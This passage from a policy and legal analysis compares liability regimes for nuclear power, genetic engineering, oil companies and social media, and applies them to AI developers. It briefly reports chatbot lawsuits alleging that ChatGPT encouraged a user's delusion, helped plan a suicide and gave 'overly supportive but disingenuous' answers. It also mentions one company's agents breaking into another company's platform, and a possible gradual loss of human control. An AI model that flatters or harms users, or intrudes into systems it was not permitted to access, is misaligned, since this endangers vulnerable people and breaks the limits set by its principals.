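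The government's share fell as the number of reactors rose. Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues (2021), in *The Price-Anderson Act*, a report for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), say that it effectively disappeared for large reactors in November 1982, when the 80th received its licence. (Smaller reactors still have the old $560 million cap, with the government paying whatever their insurance doesn't.)

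Victims could wait years for some of the money, because owners don't have to pay more than $24.7 million per reactor in any year. At that rate, paying the full contribution takes more than six years. If the damage exceeds the cap, Congress decides whether to provide more money, and the Act doesn't specify a source for it. Victims can't claim on their own insurance either, because all American property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents.

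In return, owners take on all the liability, including their suppliers', and must give up most of their legal defences after a severe release of radiation. In 2024 Congress extended the system for the fifth time, and it can now cover reactors licensed through 2065.

The largest test of the private insurance so far was the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. Insurers advanced living expenses to families who left the area, and some families returned what they hadn't spent, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. The insurers eventually paid about $71 million, including $29 million for expenses such as legal costs. The last lawsuit ended in 2003. No American accident has yet used up the private insurance.

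### Duke Power

In 1973 people living near two nuclear plants that Duke Power was building around Charlotte, North Carolina, sued to have the cap struck down. They first had to show that the Act harmed them, although no accident had happened. They argued that the plants, which would warm their lakes and put small amounts of radiation into their air, would not be built without the Act.

Duke had told Congress in 1975 that nuclear power could not play its proper role unless the Act continued. In court, however, one of its vice presidents testified that he would recommend building even without the Act, though he conceded that suppliers and investors might not cooperate. Judge McMillan (1977), in *Carolina Environmental Study Group, Inc. v. United States Atomic Energy Commission*, gave more weight to what the industry had told Congress over two decades. He found that the plants would probably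 not exist without the Act's liability cap, so the neighbours could sue.

McMillan then ruled the cap unconstitutional. He heard widely different estimates of the chance of a meltdown and declined to choose between them ("The court is not a bookie"), because even the low ones showed a real danger. He held that the cap bore no sensible relation to the possible damage and encouraged irresponsibility. He also thought the public got nothing in return. North Carolina's courts already made people who blast rock pay for damage without proof of negligence, and would surely treat a reactor the same way, so an owner who waived its defences gave up very little.

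In *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group, Inc.* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that ruling. Chief Justice Burger accepted that the industry's testimony gave the neighbours the right to sue, but he relied on the same record to uphold the cap. If companies would not build without a cap, he reasoned, Congress had a rational reason to provide one. He acknowledged that any figure would be somewhat arbitrary, but noted that Congress had promised to consider more help if $560 million was too little. He also considered a guaranteed fund that paid without proof of fault a "reasonably just substitute" for suing a company that might soon run out of money.

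Burger rejected the claim that the cap encouraged irresponsibility, pointing out that a company needed federal permission to build a reactor and again to operate it. The cap did not weaken those licensing reviews, and the owner would also lose its plant in an accident and perhaps go bankrupt.

Three Mile Island melted down nine months later, so licensing had not been enough to prevent a serious accident. But Burger's point about the owner's losses was largely right. The cleanup cost about $973 million, nearly 14 times what the insurers paid in claims and expenses. The NRC has since required owners to insure against cleanup costs as well. This protects the public if an owner can't pay, but it also reduces the loss that Burger was counting on.

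### Subsidy or fair exchange?

Critics call the cap a subsidy because it spares the industry the full cost of its worst accidents. Supporters reply that victims get money they might never win in court. A hypothetical accident shows how far each side is right. It does $100 billion of damage to the public, and the plant has one reactor and an owner with $10 billion in assets and $500 million of insurance.

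| | With the Price-Anderson Act | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Most that victims can be sure of | $16.3 billion | $10.5 billion, less other creditors' share |
| Most that the owner pays victims itself | $0.166 billion | $10 billion |

Victims do better under the Act, mainly because the owners of the other 94 reactors contribute. The owner of the reactor that had the accident does far better, because its bill falls by 98%. If that owner were worth $50 billion, victims could collect more by suing without the Act than the Act guarantees them.

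The size of the subsidy depends on how likely such an accident is. The cap leaves $83.7 billion of the damage uncovered. At WASH-740's odds of one in a million a year, the subsidy is worth about $84,000 a year for each reactor. At one in 10,000, it is worth $8.4 million, several times the $1.1 million that the average single-reactor site paid for its private insurance in 2025. There is no authoritative figure for the odds. In the 1960s and 1970s, the AEC's staff estimated that a reactor would fail to shut down in an emergency one time in 1,000, while General Electric estimated less than one time in 400 trillion.

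Three reactors released radiation in the 2011 disaster at Fukushima in Japan. The Congressional Research Service puts the harm to the public at more than $90 billion. The American cap for a similar accident would be $47.8 billion, or about half. Arceneaux and colleagues concede in their report that rare accidents could exceed the cover, but they still recommend keeping the Act with modest changes.

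The shared layer may also make the industry more careful. An owner who could have to pay $166 million per reactor for another company's mistake has reason to watch how that company runs its plants. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, describes how the industry inspects its own plants through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. When one utility ignored the institute's warnings, the institute passed them to the utility's board and the NRC, and the chief executive lost his job. Fear of regulators and of public opinion also drove this self-policing, so shared liability can't fully explain it.

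### Biologists ask for a pause

Genetic engineers had no liability cap to ask for, and much less money at stake than the nuclear industry. In 1971 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg was planning to put DNA from a monkey virus that can cause tumours in rodents into a bacterium whose relatives live in the human gut. He postponed the experiment after colleagues asked what would happen if the bacterium escaped.

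In a July 1974 letter in *Science*, Berg and ten other scientists asked researchers everywhere to join them in putting off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause tumours, to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria. The signatories included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had developed the main technique and had much to gain from using it.

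This document demanded much more than the 2023 statement on extinction risk. It named the experiments that signatories promised not to do, so a colleague could tell whether one of them had broken the promise. The signatories were giving up work that they were unusually well placed to do. The document also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to write guidelines.

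About 140 people, nearly all of them scientists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. They agreed to end the pause for most experiments and to match the precautions to the danger. Riskier work would need a more secure laboratory and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside it. The most dangerous experiments would have to wait. Lawyers at the meeting had warned the scientists that they might be liable if an organism escaped and hurt someone, which reportedly made them think more seriously about the risks.

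The NIH guidelines, issued in June 1976, set four levels of laboratory security and banned some experiments, including the deliberate release of engineered organisms. They were not law, but a university that broke them could lose its NIH funding. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, tried a genetic treatment on two patients abroad without the approval he needed at home, and the NIH took away some of his grants.

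### Why the pause held

Nobody is known to have broken the pause. Compliance was easier because only a small number of laboratories could do the experiments, and their leaders mostly knew one another. Most American researchers also depended on the NIH, which could punish a defector without going to court. The industry hardly existed yet. Stanford applied for a patent on the technique during the pause, but Boyer did not co-found Genentech, the first well-known genetic engineering company, until April 1976. Researchers also lost little by waiting, because the pause lasted only seven months and did not restrict most of biology.

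Competition over the insulin gene put the rules under strain. In 1977 researchers in San Francisco who were trying to copy the rat gene used a piece of bacterial DNA before the NIH had certified it, and later destroyed the results. The next year, a Harvard team working on the human gene had to take its experiment to a British military laboratory to get enough security. Genentech, which won the race, built its gene from chemicals, a method the guidelines treated much more leniently. As a private company, it did not have to follow the guidelines, though it said that it followed them.

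AI development in 2026 resembles the insulin race more than the 1974 research pause. Investors and customers fund the developers, so no public agency can stop their work by withdrawing a grant, and a company that paused for seven months could lose its lead.

Critics thought the scientists had kept too much control. Senator Edward Kennedy called their effort commendable but inadequate, because scientists alone had decided to impose the pause and to lift it. The historian Susan Wright argued in *Molecular Politics* (1994) that they had reduced a political question to a technical one about containment. The organisers had left biological weapons and the alteration of human genes off Asilomar's main agenda. In 1977 and 1978, Congress considered several bills to regulate the research, but scientists lobbied against them and none passed. Their early warning had therefore helped to keep control of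 the rules with an agency they knew well.

The public had a say in some places. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT while a panel of residents studied the matter. The panel let them go ahead with some extra precautions. The NIH began to relax its guidelines in the late 1970s as the feared organisms did not appear, and James Watson, who had signed Berg's letter, came to regret signing. But researchers had taken precautions throughout, so the lack of accidents doesn't prove that the warning was foolish.

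### A Price-Anderson Act for AI

Several writers have proposed something like the nuclear system for AI. Trout would make developers of the most advanced models pay for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. The developer would pay even if it had not been careless, nobody else would be liable, and the law would cap the total. Developers would have to carry insurance, partly because the company most eager to build may be the one that most underestimates the danger, and a premium makes it pay for that risk now. Trout also expects insurers to inspect developers and fund safety research, as they do in the nuclear industry.

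Making AI developers liable would differ from the nuclear law, which makes the reactor's owner liable and spares the manufacturer. An AI developer is more like the manufacturer. Trout argues that developers can do more than their customers to prevent harm, especially as models act more independently. But customers who are not liable have less reason to be careful.

The exchange could be fairer to people harmed by AI than it was to victims of nuclear accidents. McMillan thought that a reactor's neighbours could already recover damages without proving negligence. People harmed by AI generally can't count on being able to do so, so they would gain that right in return for the cap.

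Trout argues that a liability cap well above a company's means would not make it less careful, because bankruptcy already limits what it can pay. In 2024 he doubted that a cap far above $200 billion would make companies any more careful. But the November share sales left Anthropic with about $249 billion in cash, so by his reasoning the cap would now have to be considerably higher.

*Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access to pandemic agents?* (2023) is narrower, proposing compulsory insurance only for catastrophes that follow the release or theft of a model's weights, with a nuclear-style cap as an option. A developer would be liable only if there was evidence that the risk was known. The developer's public warnings could supply that evidence, which would give it a reason to stop issuing them. Trout's version avoids this problem because a victim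 would not have to show what the developer knew.

Insurers would also need to know what they were covering, and *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) expects disputes over what counts as an "AI incident". Instruments can detect a release of radiation and trace it to a plant, but a computer worm could be harder to trace to one company, since a criminal might write it with help from three companies' models and some code of their own. *Acting with AI* (2026) objects more generally that insurance determines who pays but not who was responsible, and that it may encourage carelessness unless liability also depends on how well a company controlled its system.

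The shared layer would be harder to copy in AI because there are so few frontier developers. Six companies would have to contribute about $2.6 billion each to match the reactor owners' $15.8 billion, and about $33 billion each to reach $200 billion. They use similar methods, so a flaw that caused one disaster might soon cause another. Burger upheld the nuclear cap partly because the government decided who could build and run a reactor, but no American law requires a licence to train an AI model. Altman, who once asked for a licensing requirement, has since opposed government approval.

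Private insurers may not be able to provide enough cover even for a capped system, as Anthropic warned in its prospectus. Trout proposes that the government cover the risks private insurers can't. The government did this for nuclear power in 1957, when it backed $500 million of the $560 million in cover, and the industry took 25 years to replace the government's share.

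## Oil companies and climate change

In July 1977, when Exxon had been selling oil for almost a century, one of its scientists warned its managers that burning fossil fuels could make the Earth hotter than at any time in at least 150,000 years. Over the following decades, the company questioned the science in public and then gradually accepted it, while continuing to sell oil and gas.

### What Exxon's scientists projected

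*Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) examines 32 internal ExxonMobil documents and 72 scientific papers by company scientists. Twelve of these, dating from 1977 to 2003, contained a total of 16 global temperature projections. Company scientists had built or run the models behind 12 of the projections, usually with academics, and had taken the other four from outside research.

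Ten of the 16 projections (63%) agreed with the warming that thermometers later recorded, allowing for statistical uncertainty. If all the projections in one graph or table count as a single set, ten of the 12 sets agreed (83%). The study also gave each projection a skill score, which compares its errors with those of a forecast of no temperature change. A perfect projection scores 100%, and a projection scores 67% if its errors are a third as large as those of the no-change forecast.

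| | Exxon's scientists, 1977–2003 | Academic and government scientists, 1970–2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of projections | 16 | 18 |
| Average warming per decade | 0.20 °C (± 0.04) | 0.19 °C (± 0.03) |
| Average skill score | 67% | 69% |

The global warming projections that Exxon's scientists modeled themselves had an average skill score of 72%, a measure of how well they predicted observed temperatures. The projections that NASA's James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored between 38% and 66%.

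The company's public statements were very different. A 1982 internal briefing, labelled proprietary, implied that 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide in the air would cause 1.3 °C more warming than 450. In 2015 Rex Tillerson, then chief executive, told an audience that "we do not really know" what the difference would be, because "the models simply are not that good". Company scientists had predicted that human-caused warming would become detectable in 2000, give or take five years. The UN's climate panel announced in 1995 that scientists had detected it, but in 2004 the company still said the human role was too uncertain to measure.

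Supran called the study "the nail-in-the-coffin" for the company's denials, according to the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *New study in 'Science' puts a number on what Exxon knew* (2023). Although he and Oreskes had given expert input to some of the lawsuits against oil companies, anyone can check the projections against the temperature record. A stronger objection than their involvement is that five of the 12 documents were published papers, so Exxon did not keep its science secret the way asbestos companies suppressed articles about asbestosis. But its public statements contradicted what its scientists told their managers and other scientists.

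ExxonMobil, as Exxon became after a 1999 merger, answered that people who say "Exxon knew" draw the wrong conclusions. It quoted a New York judge who had found its staff "uniformly committed to rigorously discharging their duties". But the case concerned carbon costs between 2013 and 2016, so the quotation is little evidence of whether earlier executives misled the public about the science.

### From disputed science to a risk factor

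The company's position changed slowly and unevenly. Lee Raymond, Tillerson's predecessor, wrote in 2000 that scientists did not understand the climate well enough to make reasonable predictions. Tillerson endorsed a carbon tax in 2009, but in 2013 he told shareholders that climate models were "not competent". By 2019 the company no longer disputed that greenhouse gases contribute to climate change.

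Investors heard about climate change mainly as a matter of government policy. From about 2007, ExxonMobil's yearly energy forecast assumed that governments would impose costs on carbon. In 2010 the Securities and Exchange Commission reminded companies that its existing rules could require them to disclose the effects of climate laws and of climate change itself. The climate change risk factor in ExxonMobil's annual report for 2015 began "Due to concern over the risk of climate change" and then described taxes, efficiency standards and other measures that could make the company's products more expensive and reduce demand for them. Judge Barry Ostrager later quoted the risk factor in a decision that Anderson (2020), a lawyer for the company, sent to another court.

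That passage treats other people's concern about climate change as the danger to the company. Similarly, a cigarette maker could have warned that worry about lung cancer might lead to higher tobacco taxes. The wording suited a document about the value of shares, but it admitted almost nothing that a flooded town could use against the company. Anthropic also described AI's dangers largely as business risks, but it did name a possible catastrophe for humanity.

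### People v. ExxonMobil

In 2013, shareholders began asking ExxonMobil how it was preparing for limits on emissions. Ceres, whose member investors held nearly $3 trillion, wanted to know about stranded assets, such as oil reserves that a company owns but can no longer sell profitably. Arjuna Capital and the Christopher Reynolds Foundation proposed shareholder resolutions, then withdrew them when ExxonMobil agreed to publish two reports. ExxonMobil published the reports in March 2014, and New York's attorney general later sued the company, alleging that it had misled investors in them.

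The dispute was about two different carbon costs.

| | Proxy cost | Greenhouse gas cost |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To forecast world demand for oil and gas, and so their prices | To estimate what one project would pay for its own emissions |
| Policies covered | Everything governments might do about climate change | Only the taxes and rules likely to affect that project |
| Size | About $60 a ton in 2030 and $80 in 2040, in rich countries | Usually lower, and not published |

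The state argued that investors thought ExxonMobil was charging each project the full proxy cost, when it was using lower figures that made projects look more profitable. For example, an oil project that emits a million tons of carbon dioxide in 2040 would owe $80 million that year at $80 a ton, but only $6 million if the local government taxed a fifth of the emissions at $30 a ton. ExxonMobil replied that the proxy cost did affect every project, because the company expected climate policy to reduce demand for oil and therefore its price.

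Ostrager heard 18 witnesses over twelve days in 2019, after a three-and-a-half-year investigation. On the last day, the state dropped its two most serious claims without explanation (Los Angeles Times, 2019). Those claims required proof that the company had meant to deceive investors and that investors had relied on its statements. The two remaining claims required neither, but the state still had to prove that a misstatement was material, and it lost on both.

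The judge, Ostrager, found that the company had disclosed two separate measures. One of the 2014 reports stated that business units had to include greenhouse gas costs "where appropriate", and he conceded only that the company could have put the sentence in bold type. The state's best evidence was probably Tillerson's statement to shareholders in 2016 that the company dealt with future climate policy by choosing "to put it in as a cost". Ostrager thought this fitted easily with the company's account, which seems a generous reading.

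He also held that no reasonable investor would have acted on guesses about costs 20 or 30 years away. The state had promised to call investors who had been misled, but it produced none. Its one stock analyst, Rodger Reed of Wells Fargo, had not read the reports until about a year after they came out, and they did not change his view of the company. Reed had also written that ExxonMobil "places a proxy costs of carbon on all its future developments", which was apparently the misunderstanding the state alleged, but the judge concluded that this mistake should not have affected Reed's valuation. When a state expert put the higher costs into 27 of the company's internal models, the average project still returned 12.7%.

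Part of this reasoning protects companies that are vague. ExxonMobil had never published the costs it applied to individual projects, so in the judge's view no investor could have relied on them. An AI developer would have a similar defence if it promised investors safeguards "where appropriate" but never said when it thought they were appropriate.

Ostrager called the lawsuit "ill-conceived" but wrote that he did not mean to absolve ExxonMobil of responsibility for contributing to climate change. "This is a securities fraud case, not a climate change case," he wrote. He did not decide whether the company had misled the public about the science or owed anything to people harmed by warming. The attorney general, Letitia James, insisted that ExxonMobil had misled investors but did not appeal.

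### Cities and states ask for damages

Other governments began suing over those questions in 2017, and none of their cases had reached trial by September 2026, according to Climate Solutions News' *Supreme Court to Open Term With Climate Liability Case* (2026). Some suits ask the companies to pay for sea walls and wildfire protection, some accuse them of deceiving consumers, and many do both.

The city and county of Boulder, Colorado, sued ExxonMobil and Suncor, a Canadian oil company, in 2018. The claims are for nuisance, trespass, unjust enrichment, conspiracy and breach of the state's consumer protection law, according to the Climate Litigation Database's entry for *Suncor Energy (U.S.A.) Inc. v. County Commissioners of Boulder County*. Colorado's Supreme Court let the case continue in 2025, and the companies appealed to the US Supreme Court.

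The oil companies mainly argue that federal law leaves no room for the suit. In 2011 the Supreme Court ruled that the Clean Air Act displaced federal nuisance claims over power plants' carbon emissions, which is one reason cities turned to state law. Courts have since disagreed about whether state-law claims can proceed. Mondaq contrasts a 2023 decision that let Honolulu's case continue with a 2021 decision that ended New York City's. The federal government complicated the companies' argument in February 2026, when it withdrew the finding on which it based its regulation of greenhouse gases. The companies will find it harder to argue that a federal programme rules out state lawsuits if the government says it has no such programme.

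The justices heard the case on 5 October 2026. Drugmand (2026), in *Big Oil And Boulder, Colorado Face Off At US Supreme Court*, reports that ExxonMobil's lawyer went beyond the Clean Air Act and argued that the Constitution's structure stops a state from applying its own law to emissions elsewhere, even if they cause harm inside the state. Justice Elena Kagan asked what text supported that. Chief Justice John Roberts said that people often sue at home over conduct that affects many states. But Justice Brett Kavanaugh thought Boulder faced a "wall of precedents" on pollution that crosses state lines. Boulder's lawyer replied that the case was about deception, not emissions, but several justices seemed to doubt that distinction.

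The U.S. Supreme Court may not answer the question. In *Suncor Energy, Inc. v. Commissioners of Boulder County* (2026), the justices also asked whether they have the power to hear the case, since Colorado's courts have not finished with it. Justice Samuel Alito, who owns shares in another oil company, is not taking part, so the vote could be a 4–4 tie. A tie or a dismissal would let Boulder continue its case in Colorado but would not settle the law for anyone else. The Court had not ruled by early December 2026, and Mondaq expected a decision by mid-2027. Kusnetz (2026) writes in *Supreme Court Weighs Landmark Climate Deception Case Against Oil Companies* that the ruling could decide more than two dozen similar claims. Republicans in Congress introduced bills in September to protect the companies from such suits.

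### Investors and insurers

Shareholders pushed ExxonMobil harder than any court did. In 2016, 38% of their votes supported a proposal for a report on how climate policy would affect the business, and the next year 62% did. In 2021 Engine No. 1, an investment fund with about 0.02% of the shares, persuaded other shareholders to elect three of its candidates to the board. These votes changed what the company disclosed and who oversaw it, but they did not make it move away from oil. In 2024 it completed its roughly $60 billion purchase of Pioneer, a large American oil producer. That year it also sued the investment firm Arjuna Capital over another climate proposal, and a judge dismissed the case after Arjuna promised not to submit such proposals again.

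Climate lawsuits have a small but measurable effect on share prices. *Impacts of climate litigation on firm value* (Sato, Gostlow and colleagues, 2024) examined filings and rulings in 108 cases against American and European companies. After a new lawsuit or an unfavourable ruling, the company's shares fell by 0.41% on average. Shares in the largest fossil fuel producers fell by 0.57% after a filing and 1.50% after an unfavourable ruling. An earlier version of the study found no significant effect for lawsuits against other kinds of company. JD Supra puts the average loss from an unfavourable ruling at $360 million, though a few very large companies may skew that figure.

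A company worth $400 billion would lose about $2.3 billion in value when someone sued it, and $6 billion, or 1.5%, when a judge ruled against it. But share prices often move by more than 1.5% on an ordinary day, so the effect shows up only as an average over many cases. It is also unclear from the drop what investors feared. A loss of $6 billion could mean they saw a 10-percentage-point greater chance of the company paying $60 billion, or simply expected a lot of bad publicity.

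The New York trial showed how hard it is to interpret a single fall in a share price. The state's expert estimated investors' losses at up to $1.6 billion, based on three dates when news of investigations or lawsuits came out. ExxonMobil's shares fell significantly on only one of them, after a newspaper reported in January 2016 that California was investigating whether the company had lied about climate risks. A front-page story about New York's investigation had caused no significant fall two months earlier. Ostrager pointed out that an investigation is bad news for a company even if the company turns out to be innocent.

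Whether an insurer has to pay can depend on what the company knew. In 2012 Virginia's Supreme Court ruled that an insurer did not have to defend the power company AES against a climate lawsuit by an Alaskan village. The village claimed that AES had released greenhouse gases deliberately and that warming was the natural result, and the court held that this was not an "accident" under the policy. In 2024, however, Hawaii's Supreme Court held that harm can be an accident even if the company knew of the risk, provided that it neither intended the harm nor was practically certain of it. The insurer in that case still did not have to cover the claim, because its policy excluded pollution. An AI developer that admits to a 10% chance of catastrophe would probably still be covered under Hawaii's test, but under Virginia's an insurer could use the admission to argue that the catastrophe was not an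 accident.

### Which obstacles would AI developers share?

Climate plaintiffs have to connect one company to a harm with millions of causes. In December 2021 a wildfire destroyed roughly 1,000 buildings in Boulder County. Suppose such a fire does $2 billion of damage, warming has raised the yearly chance of one from 4% to 5%, and a company's fuel accounts for 3% of the carbon dioxide that caused the warming. Warming then accounts for a fifth of the risk, or $400 million of the damage, and the company's share is 3% of that, or $12 million. If the plaintiff can recover only for deception, and honesty would have cut the company's sales by a tenth, the figure drops to $1.2 million.

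An AI accident could be much easier to trace to a particular company than the harm from climate change. When one company's agents broke into another's platform in July 2026, nobody needed statistics to work out whose agents they were. Responsibility for harm that builds up gradually through many companies' models, such as a slow loss of human control, would be as hard to divide as responsibility for climate change. After a single large cyberattack, the plaintiff's main difficulty would more likely be that a criminal or a careless customer, rather than the developer, had directly caused the harm. Oil companies can also blame the customers who burn their fuel, but those customers are using it as intended.

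Federal law currently gives AI developers a weaker defence than it gives oil companies, because Congress has not regulated the safety of AI models as the Clean Air Act regulates emissions. Congress could still pass a statute protecting developers, as it did for cigarette makers. If the Supreme Court accepts in the Boulder case that a state can't apply its own law to out-of-state conduct that affects the whole country, a developer that trained its model in California could try the same argument against a victim in Ohio.

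Public knowledge of the danger would be a bigger obstacle to a deception suit against an AI developer than it has been to climate suits. In January 2025 a New York judge dismissed New York City's consumer protection suit against oil companies. The city had argued that consumers cared about climate change and knew that fossil fuels caused it, and the judge did not see how the companies' silence about it could have deceived those same consumers. Oil companies can make this argument even though they spent years casting doubt on the science. AI developers could make it more strongly because they have publicised the danger themselves, but it would not help a developer that had concealed a specific test result.

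## Social media and chatbot injury trials

On consecutive days in March 2026, two juries ruled against Meta after seeing what its employees had written about harm to young users. Neither case depended on a public admission. People who say chatbots injured them are now bringing similar claims against AI developers, whose leaders have said a great deal publicly about AI's risks.

### The verdicts against Meta and YouTube

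On 24 March a New Mexico jury found that Meta had misled the public about the safety of Facebook and Instagram and put young users at risk of sexual exploitation and damage to their mental health. It set the penalty at $375 million, according to MediaPost's *Meta Found Liable For Violating New Mexico Consumer Protection Law* (2026). State law caps penalties at $5,000 per violation, so the total implies at least 75,000 violations.

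The next day a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube were negligent in designing and running their platforms. The plaintiff, whom the court called K.G.M., said she became addicted to the platforms as a child. The jury put 70% of the blame on Meta and awarded her $6 million, half of it in punitive damages. California allows punitive damages only on clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud.

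Stanford Law School's *Architectural Negligence* argues that the plaintiffs won these cases in discovery. Internet companies usually try to end a lawsuit before that stage by citing Section 230, a federal law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. These plaintiffs sued instead over Meta's own assurances and design choices such as feeds that never end. The judges let those claims proceed, so Meta had to hand over its documents.

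Jurors in New Mexico heard about employee warnings that Meta had disregarded and about an undercover operation in which state investigators posed as children. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director, had told Mark Zuckerberg in 2021 about a company survey in which roughly one in eight Instagram users aged 13 to 15 reported an unwanted sexual advance in the previous week. Jurors in Los Angeles heard about a Meta study of 1,000 teenagers and their parents, which found that parental supervision did little to prevent compulsive use.

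This evidence identified the product, the people at risk and the harm. In New Mexico it also contradicted what Meta had told the public.

Both cases continued after the verdicts. In June the Los Angeles judge refused to overturn the award, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). Both companies had appealed by mid-July, according to 630 KHOW's *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict* (2026). In August the New Mexico judge ruled that Meta was a public nuisance, meaning it had unreasonably interfered with a right the whole public shares. Law360's *Meta Owes Another $567M To Address Harm To NM Kids* reports that the judge also told Meta to protect its youngest users. Meta must pay an extra $567 million, bringing the total to $942 million. The extra money will help fund state programmes, according to Moon's *Court orders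 Meta to pay an additional $567 million in New Mexico* (2026).

K.G.M.'s award costs Meta $4.2 million, about eleven minutes of its 2025 revenue. But thousands of other people have similar claims, and 2,000 awards of that size would cost Meta $8.4 billion. A state can win sums that large in a single case because it can collect a penalty for each violation. New Mexico's separate $25 billion privacy ruling against Meta was also for deceiving users, including about content moderation, according to Associated Press' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (2026).

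### When safety research becomes evidence

Meta would have been better off in court if nobody had done the survey of unwanted advances. This gives every company a reason to study less or write less down.

There is some evidence that Meta responded this way, but years before the verdicts. In 2021 a former employee, Frances Haugen, leaked internal research, including a slide saying that Instagram made body image problems worse for one in three teenage girls. In 2025 current and former researchers told Congress that, after the leak, Meta's lawyers began to screen, edit and sometimes veto studies of children's safety in virtual reality. Meta denied suppressing research and said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues in its virtual reality division since the start of 2022.

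Court filings also describe a 2020 project in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta ended the project. Plaintiffs say Meta buried the result, while Meta says the method was flawed. Meta seems to have restricted some sensitive research, but none of this shows that it did less safety research overall, or that it restricted research only because it feared lawsuits.

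A hypothetical example shows when a company saves money by not studying whether its product is harmful. The company thinks there is a 20% chance that a feature harms children, and a $1 million study would show whether it does. If the feature is harmful, fixing it would cost the company $40 million, and leaving it unchanged would cause $50 million of damage. Victims win half the time if they have no internal documents. If they can prove that the company knew, they always win and receive another $50 million in punitive damages. The table gives the company's average cost under three sets of rules.

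| What the company does | Rules as described | Victims also always win if it did no study | As before, but no study can be used in court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does no study | $5 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| Does the study and fixes any harm | $9 million | $9 million | $9 million |
| Does the study and ignores the result | $21 million | $21 million | $6 million |

If courts admit a company's internal research as evidence but don't hold the company liable for failing to study a product feature, it won't study the feature. If courts do hold it liable for failing to look, its cheapest choice is to study the feature and fix it. But if the law then keeps all research out of court, the company does best by doing the study and ignoring the findings. Protection for safety research should therefore depend on the company acting on the results.

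Courts already hold some companies liable for failing to investigate, as they did the asbestos manufacturers in Borel. In a 2011 patent case, the Supreme Court held that a defendant can count as knowing a fact if it believed the fact was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it. A message cancelling a study because of what it might find would be good evidence of that. Without such a message, a plaintiff has a harder case, because the penalties for destroying evidence don't apply to a study the company never ran.

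Involving lawyers doesn't always keep research secret. In October 2025, a judge in Washington, DC, ruled that Meta had to hand over some communications with its lawyers, after finding evidence that the lawyers had advised researchers to remove or block findings to limit the company's liability.

Reporting duties can help by making silence an offence in itself. American drug makers, for example, must report serious and unexpected side effects to the regulator within 15 days. Such duties don't cover problems a company never looked for, so they work best alongside a duty to test, which the EU's AI Act imposes on providers of the most capable models.

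After a plane crash, lawyers in a damages suit can use the facts that National Transportation Safety Board investigators gathered, but not the Board's conclusions. A similar law for AI could protect a safety team's frank opinions and still let victims see the test results. Frontier developers also have less freedom than Meta to stop investigating risks, because outside evaluators now work inside some of them and can record what they find.

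### Four lawsuits over chatbots

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which makes the Character.AI chatbots, in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. Her lawyers quoted co-founder Noam Shazeer as saying that large companies saw too much risk to their brands to launch anything fun. They used the remark to suggest that he had left Google to release something he knew Google considered unsafe. A federal judge in Florida let most of the claims proceed in May 2025. Character Technologies and Google, also a defendant, agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury considered the remark.

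The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI and Altman that August. They allege that ChatGPT helped him plan his death and that OpenAI's monitoring had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. Proving the flagging would show that OpenAI's systems had detected danger to a particular user, which could support punitive damages as well as negligence. OpenAI denies responsibility. It says that ChatGPT told Raine to seek help more than 100 times and that he broke its terms of use.

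On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI wrote that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". This admission is close to ideal for a plaintiff because it describes a specific weakness in the product on sale. But its date limits its value, since the Raines must show that OpenAI knew of the weakness before April.

Families of victims of a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026 have also sued OpenAI. The company has confirmed that it banned the attacker's account in June 2025 over violent content and did not tell the police until after the attack. Staff had reportedly debated whether to alert the police. The families cite this as evidence that OpenAI knew a particular person was dangerous. OpenAI says the account did not meet its threshold of a credible and imminent risk at the time.

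Because the victims were bystanders, the families must show that OpenAI had a duty to protect strangers from one of its users. California imposed such a duty on psychotherapists in 1976, in a case where a patient had told his therapist that he meant to kill a particular woman. Courts have not settled whether an AI company has a similar duty, or whether banning a user over violent content is close enough to hearing such a threat.

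Michael Lines, a 34-year-old Californian with bipolar disorder, survived a suicide attempt on 28 March 2025. According to Tech Justice Law's *Complaint*, ChatGPT had encouraged his belief that he was Jesus Christ, and when he worried that he was deluded, it told him doubt was "part of the journey". Most of his seven claims concern defective design and failure to warn. Another is negligent undertaking, which rests on the idea that anyone who takes on protecting others must do so with reasonable care. This claim is one way to treat a company's safety mission as a promise.

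The complaint uses public statements to show what OpenAI knew. It quotes a departing safety leader's 2024 warning that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and Altman's reply that the company had "a lot more to do". It also quotes OpenAI's later admission that its model GPT-4o had given "overly supportive but disingenuous" answers.

OpenAI has a good reply to that last quotation, which is about a later version than the one Lines had used. It published the admission on 29 April 2025, a month after his suicide attempt, when it was withdrawing an update released only days earlier. His lawyers need evidence that earlier versions had the same fault and that OpenAI knew it. The conversations they quote are better evidence of the fault than of OpenAI's knowledge.

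No jury appears to have decided an injury suit against OpenAI by early December 2026.

### Is a chatbot a product, and is its output speech?

Two people needed liver transplants after eating wild mushrooms they had picked relying on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*. In 1991 the Ninth Circuit ruled that they could not sue the publisher under strict product liability, because the information in a book is not a product. The court distinguished books from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them much like a compass, and suggested that faulty software might also be a product.

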